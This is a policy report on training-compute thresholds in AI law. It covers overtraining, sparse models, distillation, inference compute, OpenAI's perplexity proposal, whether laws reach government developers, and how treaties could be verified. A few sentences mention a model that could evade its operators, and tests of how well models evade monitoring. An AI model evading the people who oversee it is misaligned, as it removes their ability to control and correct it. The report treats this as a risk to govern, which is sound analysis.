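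The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published before SB 53 passed, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to allow changes to the metric as well as the number.

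These lines work best if models with similar training FLOP have similar abilities. A developer's plans for serving can break that link.

### Equally good models on opposite sides of a line

In one of Sardana and colleagues' examples, a company that expects heavy use trains a 13.6-billion-parameter model instead of an equally good 30-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller model takes about 1.29 times as many FLOP to train. A developer with few users would build the larger model.

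Both models are far below any legal threshold, but the formula gives the same ratio at every scale. If a government trained a compute-optimal model with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a company that overtrained to the same degree would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. The EU's threshold falls between the two, so the presumption of systemic risk would apply only to the company's model, although the two models are equally good.

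A dense model of any size other than the compute-optimal one needs more training FLOP to reach the same quality, so a threshold based on commercial models will always be too high for dense models built without serving pressure. Suppose commercial models become worrying at 10²⁶ FLOP. To also cover compute-optimal models of the same quality, the threshold would have to be 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if companies overtrain as much as in Sardana and colleagues' example. If the commercial models are a quarter of the compute-optimal size, it would have to be 3.4 × 10²⁵, or 2.2 × 10²⁵ with the corrected constants.

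Whether this matters depends on how fast frontier training runs grow. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that compute for pretraining language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and thinks growth has slowed since. The table shows how many months frontier training runs would take to grow by the same factor as each gap. The 2.5-fold rate is only an illustration of slower growth.

| Size of the overtrained model, relative to its compute-optimal equal | Training FLOP, relative to its equal | Months of growth at 5× a year | Months of growth at 2.5× a year |
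|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (the 13.6-billion-parameter model) | 1.29 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.25, DeepMind's constants | 2.9 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.25, corrected constants | 4.5 | 11 | 20 |

An error of two or three months is small, given that policymakers were choosing between round numbers ten times apart. The last two rows show errors of a year or more, but few frontier models are likely to be in those rows. A developer that shrank a frontier model to a quarter of its compute-optimal size would probably run out of text to train it on.

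The largest gaps are among small models. Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is far below any threshold. By the corrected formula, an equally good compute-optimal model would have about 34 billion parameters and take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth as much.

Public developers can overtrain too. Training Apertus 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while an equally good model with 187 billion parameters would have taken about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The Swiss team's decision to train a smaller model therefore brought Apertus closer to the EU's compute threshold.

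### Sparse models

Sparsity has a larger effect on the count, because the 6ND rule counts only active parameters. By Sarkar and colleagues' formula, a model with a sparsity ratio of 2 to 1 needs 3.8 times the training compute of a 25-to-1 model to reach the same loss. If that held for much larger budgets, a 25-to-1 model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would match a 2-to-1 model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵. The formula comes from runs thousands of times smaller, so the exact figure is unreliable.

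This gap is mostly between older and newer designs, because governments and companies both save training compute by building sparse models. But a company with large batches has reason to make its models somewhat sparser, which lowers its training FLOP. Raising sparsity from 25:1 to 67:1 would cut the compute needed for the same loss by about 24%. The overtraining in Sardana and colleagues' example adds 29%, so a company that did both would use almost the same training FLOP as a government that did neither. Combining two formulas this way is crude, but it shows that once models are sparse, the company's count need not be higher.

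The Apertus team kept a dense design because it couldn't risk a failed experiment. A public developer that makes the same choice will reach a training-compute threshold sooner than a company with an equally good sparse model.

### What goes into the count

A distilled model's training compute depends on which steps are counted. For example, a student with 30 billion active parameters might learn from a teacher with 300 billion, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the teacher over the student's text takes another 9 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. Training the teacher took 2.7 × 10²⁵, which raises the total to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The student is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only its own training counts, and above it on the other two totals.

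Under the AI Act's preamble, training compute includes computation for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. That seems to cover running the teacher model, but the preamble doesn't mention the teacher's own training. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

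Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training a model on it. If a developer generates text with a model of N parameters and keeps one token in ten, each kept token takes 20N FLOP to generate, while training a model of the same size on it takes 6N. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

The choice of what to count matters less for reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts takes about a quarter of the arithmetic if training uses every token once, so excluding that compute would lower the total only modestly. Ord says that under the AI Act, inference during training counts as training compute.

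These rules don't help much when the teacher model belongs to someone else. A laboratory that trains its model on a commercial model's outputs benefits from that model's training run, but it usually doesn't know how many FLOP the run took because companies rarely publish the figure.

### Compute that a threshold leaves out

Computation after release doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a review of the AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, found that none attaches a duty to inference. California's definition is also limited to training.

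Leaving serving compute out of the threshold does little harm for ordinary use. The company with 500 million users in the earlier comparison would use about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP on serving in two years, four times as much as on training. Answering more people's questions doesn't make a model more capable, although using more compute on a single question can.

Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much pretraining compute. He suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. To make up that thousandfold difference in training compute, each tenfold increase in inference would have to be worth at least a 5.6-fold increase in pretraining. At the low end of the estimate, 10,000 times as much inference would be worth only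 an 81-fold increase. Ord adds that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, though companies keep finding ways to delay this leveling off.

Developers with few users can most easily spend more compute on each answer. If an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens, 10,000 times as much is 100 million tokens, which would cost $131 at Erdil's estimate of $1.31 per million for Llama 3.1 405B. An intelligence agency could pay this for every question that mattered to it. A company with 500 million users couldn't pay it for every question they asked, although a paying customer might choose to for a few. A training threshold can therefore lead regulators to underestimate the agency's capabilities, because the agency may need fewer training FLOP to reach a given quality and can afford to improve the model's results by spending more on each problem.

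Ord considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference compute. He notes that it would complicate the rules and blur the clear boundary that makes thresholds useful.

Regulators could instead try to govern inference directly, for example by monitoring how customers use a model. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for doing this and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Rules on inference might work for companies but not for the developers most likely to use enormous amounts of inference on a few problems.

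### The threshold as a first filter

Training thresholds can pick out models that deserve further testing, even if they don't rank models accurately. Ansari, though critical of current rules, agrees that thresholds are useful as a "pre-screen". Ord also thinks dropping them would be a mistake, because the most capable models will probably still be trained with a lot of compute, and those models benefit from extra inference too.

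An error of 1.29 times is acceptable in a filter, but the filter fails if its threshold is above the models that regulators most want to examine. This has already happened at 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and a main author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, and some took much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

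The statement allows exceptions. In the same discussion, Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that several Opus models used less.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Nesov guesses that methods which became available in 2026 help about as much as tripling pretraining compute. If he is right, one year of better methods changed how capable a model is for a given amount of training FLOP by more than moderate overtraining does, and by about as much as overtraining a model at a quarter of its compute-optimal size.

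Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The lower threshold would also allow for the error from overtraining. Even with the corrected constants, a compute-optimal model that matches a quarter-size commercial model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than double the new threshold.

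David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models, and that compliance would burden smaller developers most. McCandlish's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, undermine the first point. If most of this year's Claude models are below 10²⁶ FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The burden on small developers is a better objection, and lawmakers could address it by keeping the duties light for a model that passes its first tests.

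All the public models in the previous section's table would fall below the lower threshold. Apertus comes closest, at a little under two-thirds of it.

### Testing the model or counting the whole organisation

A regulator could choose a measure that depends less on how a developer plans to serve its model. The table compares five candidates with training FLOP.

| Measure | Is it higher for an overtrained commercial model than for its compute-optimal equal? | Does it reflect reinforcement learning? | Does it reflect extra compute on each problem? |
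|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Yes, by 1.29 to about 5.5 times in the examples above | Yes, as compute | No |
| Capability tests | No, with equal attempts | Yes | Only if testers allow enough |
| Revenue or users | Yes, if the equal has no customers | No | No |
| All compute, including serving | Yes, often by far more than training FLOP | Yes, as compute | Yes, as compute |
| Research compute | Slightly | Yes, as compute | Only during research |
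| Perplexity | No | No | No |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. But testers have to decide how much compute to allow for each problem, so serving costs can still affect the results. Two equally good models of different sizes should score about the same if each gets 16 attempts. If each gets $10 instead, the smaller one can make more attempts and may score higher. A test that allows only what an ordinary subscriber would spend will underestimate what an agency could do with the same model at $131 a question. Ord suggests that regulators assume large inference budgets when they test. He notes that existing law lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, whereas California could not do so under SB 53.

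Tests also have practical weaknesses. They give a full answer only once a model exists, and according to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Regulators can still use a training threshold to identify which models to prepare tests for.

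Other proposals apply thresholds to the whole company. Ord sees some merit in this because a company could greatly improve its internal models without outsiders knowing. But a threshold based on revenue or the number of users depends entirely on serving models, so a laboratory with no customers would never reach it.

Counting all the organisation's chips is hardly better. Over two years, the company with 500 million users would use about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on its final training run and serving combined, about 23 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the agency with 300 analysts would use for an equally good model.

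A threshold based on an organisation's total research and development compute would avoid most of this problem. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If the other 90% stayed the same, a final run with 29% more FLOP would raise the total by about 3%. Such a threshold would also include compute used for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased teacher models, which a count for one model can miss. To apply it, regulators would need to know how an organisation divides its chips between research and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish that division.

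### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). The measure applies in the same way to overtrained and compute-optimal models. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two carry the same information. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

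Companies would agree on a series of limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, had called for agreed limits of this kind, with safeguards in place before each step up.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities run from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2 at the end of that range. (The losses earlier in this report are higher because they come from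 different text.)

Perplexity is clearly better than FLOP for the comparison between companies and governments. Sardana and colleagues chose their 13.6-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models to have the same loss, so a perplexity limit would apply to both or to neither. The limit wouldn't depend on whose compute trained a teacher model or how a developer counted synthetic data. It would also account for better algorithms, which lower the loss even when compute stays the same. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that one METR employee, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to compute alone for that reason.

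Loss doesn't perfectly predict ability, even before reinforcement learning. Very sparse models do worse on some tasks than denser models with the same loss, so a perplexity limit would be slightly stricter on them. An overtrained model may also lose more ability in fine-tuning than a model with the same loss that wasn't overtrained.

Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models. thezvi points out that scores depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens. If one model's tokens are 10% longer on average, its loss per token will be about 10% higher even if it predicts the same passage equally well. That is more than the 8% difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had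 trained on.

More seriously, perplexity measures only pretraining. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2's perplexity was barely better than GPT-4's, although OpenAI released the models almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity, so perplexity, like a FLOP threshold, doesn't account for test-time compute.

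Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, made this point central to his reply of 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit. He argues that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that limiting it would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

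Results from Anthropic's own models support his claim. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 reasoning model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different text, and the scores come from different test settings, but neither affects the comparison of loss among the three Sonnet models.

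Radar Digital cites METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. But the rise in capability scores hasn't sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and of AI's share of the work of building new systems. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes would take part. At a government laboratory, both this plan and a perplexity limit would need the laboratory's cooperation. An inspector can estimate the maximum training FLOP without running the model. Measuring perplexity requires running the model on text it wasn't trained on, which a classified programme would have little reason to allow.

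## Which laws on frontier AI reach government developers

Suppose the agency with 300 analysts trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is above every training-compute threshold now in law, but the agency would probably have no duties under California's or New York's statute. A threshold matters only if the law covers the developer, and legislators wrote most of these laws with companies in mind. The agency's duties under the EU's AI Act would depend on what it used the model for.

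### A ministry's model under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of a regulated developer includes governments. A provider can be a "public authority, agency or other body" as well as a person or company, according to the current text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but did not change this definition, according to Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

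The developer of a general-purpose model becomes a provider only by placing the model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A company that gives a model away to attract customers meets that condition. A ministry that trains a model for its own staff does not supply it to anyone, and a public university that publishes a model for other researchers may not be acting commercially.

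The rules for AI systems, meaning the software that a developer builds around a model, are wider because they also apply when a developer puts a system into service, which includes using it in-house. Under Recital 97 of the Act's preamble, reproduced online by Mishcon de Reya, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving third parties and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

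An environment ministry might train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use it only to summarise its own files. Under the recital, the model counts as on the market once the ministry builds it into an assistant for its staff. The exception for internal processes would cover a smaller model but not this one, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A welfare ministry that used a model to help decide benefit claims would lose the exception whatever the model's size, because the decisions affect people's rights.

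This reading could fail in court. Recitals help judges interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, and the binding article mentions only placing models on the market, not putting them into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internally used models, but argues that it covers most of them, mainly because developers nearly always build such models into systems. It also argues that a company using a model in its own business is already using it commercially. That argument works for OpenAI but not for a ministry, so the case for covering the ministry is weaker.

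One of the Act's two most important exclusions for governments covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work. It applies to both an intelligence agency and its contractor, but only while the use stays exclusive. If the agency lent its system to the tax office, the exclusion would no longer cover it.

The Act also excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research reads this exclusion narrowly. It contrasts scientific research with work aimed at a product, and takes its examples from EU chemicals law, which is written for laboratory-scale experiments. But Apollo concedes that the European Commission might extend the exclusion to science on the scale of CERN's particle collider. A large government science model would then have a good claim to fall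 outside the Act.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both regulate a "frontier developer", a person who trains a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

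New York's law defines "person" with a list of individuals, companies and associations that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental, so the law almost certainly doesn't cover state or federal agencies. New York also exempts academic AI research at its universities, as well as Empire AI, a publicly backed computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no academic exemption.

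SB 53 doesn't define "person", so whether it covers government developers depends on how California courts read the word in general. The Supreme Court of California has described a rule that "person" doesn't include the state or its subdivisions if including them would infringe their sovereign powers, unless the legislature shows that it meant to include them. The rule doesn't protect the state where no sovereign power is at stake. In *Wells v. One2One Learning*, the court decided that public school districts are not "persons" under the state's false claims law. The legislature can define "person" to include agencies, as it did in *Public Resources Code section 21066*, which lists the state, its agencies and, as far as federal law permits, the United States.

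SB 53 has no such list, so a state agency that trained a model for its own work would have a good argument that the law doesn't cover it. A public university that sold access to a model would have a weaker argument, since selling access is hardly an exercise of sovereign power. Federal agencies are practically out of reach, because states generally can't regulate them without Congress's consent. Both laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

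### Revenue tests

Even if a court treated a government laboratory as a person, the laboratory would probably be exempt from the heavier duties. Under both laws, those duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or penalty | Does it apply to a developer with no revenue? |
|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York | Yes |
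| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Yes, but only if outsiders get access to it |
| Protect employees who report dangers (California) | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Civil penalties, up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York | No |

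A developer that sells no access can therefore train a model of any size for its own use, and has to do little more than file a report if something goes badly wrong. The attorney general couldn't fine it for failing to report. But California lets employees who assess or manage safety risks sue the developer if it punishes them for reporting a danger.

The affiliate rule stops a large company from moving its most capable model into a subsidiary with no customers. It does not cover a laboratory that runs on public money unless tax revenue or a budget allocation counts as "gross revenues", which neither law defines.

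The California Legislature spared some developers the heavier duties in SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the bill's findings. That reason fits a start-up better than a government that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, any changes needed for the heavier duties to apply to "well-resourced frontier developers". A test based on spending rather than revenue would cover a rich laboratory with no sales, but the legislature would still have to extend the law to public bodies.

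### Federal measures

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also concentrated on companies. It required those developing very large models to report to the government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a further rule that required reports to the government from cloud providers with clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. The rule for model developers didn't require government agencies to report their own large training runs.

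The 2026 arrangements follow the same pattern. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article treats the result as licensing in practice.

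None of this would restrain an agency that kept its own model in-house, because there would be no release to delay and the government would already have access. Export controls restrict transfers to other countries and to foreign nationals, so they could stop a contractor from publishing a model but not an agency from using it domestically. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration won't disclose details of the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it has any terms for government models.

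Three major proposals are before Congress, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A contractor that published a model would need approval, but an agency that kept its model on a classified network would not, because it would never release the model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Both measures fit a contractor better than an agency, because people can sue the federal government only where Congress allows it. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities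 grow, but an agency's research could escape that limit unless the final text named agencies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so even a contractor would mainly face evaluation and the risk of a block.

The proposed regulator, an office in the Commerce Department, could give orders to Arcee or OpenAI but would struggle to overrule the Department of Energy or the Pentagon. The president settles disputes between departments and may be the one who wants the model.

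### Genesis-Science-1 as a test case

Genesis-Science-1 will take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the rough estimate in the section on public models. That is below the EU, California and New York thresholds, so it doesn't yet matter who is responsible for the model under those laws. The table uses a hypothetical 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP successor that Arcee and the Department of Energy develop on the same terms, with Arcee training the model and releasing the weights.

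| Law or proposal | Department of Energy | Arcee |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not bound | Bound if it supplies the model commercially in the EU |
| SB 53 | Not bound | Bound, with the lighter duties |
| RAISE Act | Not bound | Bound if it develops, deploys or operates the model in New York, with the lighter duties |
| June 2026 framework | Not bound | Voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | Probably not bound for internal use | Would need approval before release |
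| SAFE AI Act | Probably not bound | Would face evaluators and liability |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not bound | Would face evaluation and a possible block |

Arcee would probably have only the lighter state duties because a company recently valued at just over $1 billion is unlikely to have $500 million in annual revenue. The department's budget wouldn't change that, because affiliates have to be persons that control each other or share an owner, and sponsoring a project isn't control. The state definitions would cover a sponsor as a person who "initiated the training of" a model only if the sponsor also used or intended to use the necessary compute. Arcee secured the compute for Genesis-Science-1.

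The RAISE Act might apply if a national laboratory did the training. The Department of Energy owns most of these laboratories, but universities and private contractors run them. The contractor that runs Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York is a "person" under the act, although the department isn't, and its contract income might put it above the $500 million threshold. Two identical, publicly funded training runs could therefore be treated differently depending on whether the department or a contractor employs the engineers. Federal law could still block the state from enforcing the act's duties against the contractor.

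### Reasons to exempt governments

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* sets out the reasons the EU gives in the preamble for the military exclusion. The EU treaty leaves national security to member states, and the EU considers public international law the better framework for military matters.

There are also practical reasons to exempt government developers. An adversary could use a published risk plan to learn what a model can do and where its safeguards are weak. A fine on an agency only moves public money from one account to another. Agencies also answer to ministers, legislators and courts in ways that companies don't, so extending a law meant to make companies accountable may add little.

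The first argument against exempting government developers is that a model that can help design a pathogen, or evade the people who run it, is just as dangerous in a ministry as in a company. The ordinary checks on government are also weakest in classified work, where few legislators can see the programme and no customer can complain about it. Another reason for concern is that, as noted earlier, an agency can afford far more test-time compute on each problem than a company can.

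The limits of an exemption are also hard to enforce. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the EU's exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Police who use a model to watch a suspected terrorist group could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

An agency's need for secrecy is a good reason to let it keep its tests unpublished, but not to let it skip them. SB 53 already makes this distinction for companies, which can redact national-security information from published documents. Large developers also send the state summaries of their internal risks in confidence. A government could accept similar duties and report to inspectors with security clearance. The case for an exemption is even weaker for a science model that the government plans to release, since anyone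 will be able to study it.

### Rules that governments make for themselves

A president or prime minister can simply order agencies to test their models. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for national-security AI prohibited some uses, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of others. Its main duties depended on how agencies used AI, so a model's training compute mattered little. Such orders can cover classified work quickly, but they last only as long as the leadership wants them; Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, for example, lasted less than fifteen months.

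Legislatures can make more durable rules. California law requires the Department of Technology to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy. Legislatures also control the money. SB 53 sets out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but those provisions take effect only if the state funds them, and a consortium must first recommend how to govern the cluster and who may use it. A legislature could similarly refuse to fund any government training run above 10²⁵ FLOP until the agency agreed to tests and a closed report to a committee, though the committee would still depend on the agency to report the size of the run.

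### Treaty limits and the problem of verification

Governments can also bind one another by treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set limits on training compute. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban it from 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre, in separate proposals, would ban training above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵.

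The compute limit in a ban matters a great deal for public developers. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out half the models in the earlier table of public projects, including Apertus, and would rule out Genesis-Science-1 if the estimate of its size is right. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the agency with 300 analysts could train its model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it got a licence.

Miotti and colleagues would also limit computing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10²⁰. A speed limit restricts what a state can do with a finished model as well as what it can train. The research programme with 10,000 agents needs about 8,300 chips with a combined speed of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. If all those chips counted as one cluster, the programme would break Miotti and colleagues' limit but not Aguirre's, even if it never trained a model.

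A treaty works only if its members can detect one another's violations. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into monitoring the chips that countries declare, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible. Inspectors can stay at declared sites and, as a last resort, cut the power. Very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, which makes new chips easier to track. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the treaty's limit falls, because a smaller site is enough to exceed it.

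The table combines their findings with the earlier assumptions that hidden training runs use 8-bit arithmetic and reach 40% of the chips' theoretical speed.

| Training compute | H100s needed to reach it in about five months | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | Satellites can usually find it unless someone conceals it |
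| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | Its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10,000-chip line comes from a single study that used a computer program to identify data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but a site that a state deliberately hides will be harder to find than those in the study. Records of chip ownership help only a little. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search would leave roughly a million of the world's 20 million or so AI chips unaccounted for.

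The strictest proposals are therefore the hardest to verify. A state could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a building that nobody would notice. To exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a few months, it would need an enormous site, and a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would take four years to reach that limit.

Better hardware could reduce the need to find every building. If each chip kept a trustworthy count of its own operations, inspectors could compare the counts with what a government had declared. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, including these counters and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are also the least developed. The counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, some of which may have no counter. Ansari recommends aiming for chips that show signs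 of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, because a determined state could probably defeat any safeguard meant to prevent tampering.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether verification is technically possible. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after one of them caught the other.

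## What commercial models tell forecasters about the capability frontier

A government trying to guess what a rival's secret laboratory could build has little evidence except the models that companies release. Forecasters collect these models' release dates, prices and test scores in databases, fit lines to the prices and scores over time, and extend them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) splits training compute into spending on hardware, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run, and projects each from past models. It found that compute for the largest runs was growing 4.6-fold a year. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

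The database includes only publicly known models. The researchers acknowledged this but thought the largest models at any time would probably be public. That assumption looks weaker now that OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model. No one can properly check the projection of 30 models either, because companies rarely publish their training compute.

Companies also release only the models they expect to be worth serving, which can badly distort trends in model size. If the leak and Erdil's estimate are right, OpenAI's best model on sale shrank to a ninth of its size in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Extending that trend another 14 months would have predicted a best model of 22 billion parameters in July 2025. Erdil points out that extending the growth before 2023 would have predicted nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Prices are no more reliable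 a guide to size, because the markups are unknown.

### On sale, in house and possible

Released models are direct evidence only of how capable the best model on sale is. A company may hold a better one that it hasn't released. Someone could also train a better model than any company holds by using enough existing chips for a single run.

Anthropic's models in April 2026 give a rough measure of how far a company's best model is ahead of the one it sells to everyone. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's results on its own index of capability tests, where its best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, was 1.0 point above that trend, and Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, was 5.8 points above it. The difference is about four months of progress at that rate, though it may be overstated because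 Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks in its own index.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data about both released and unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

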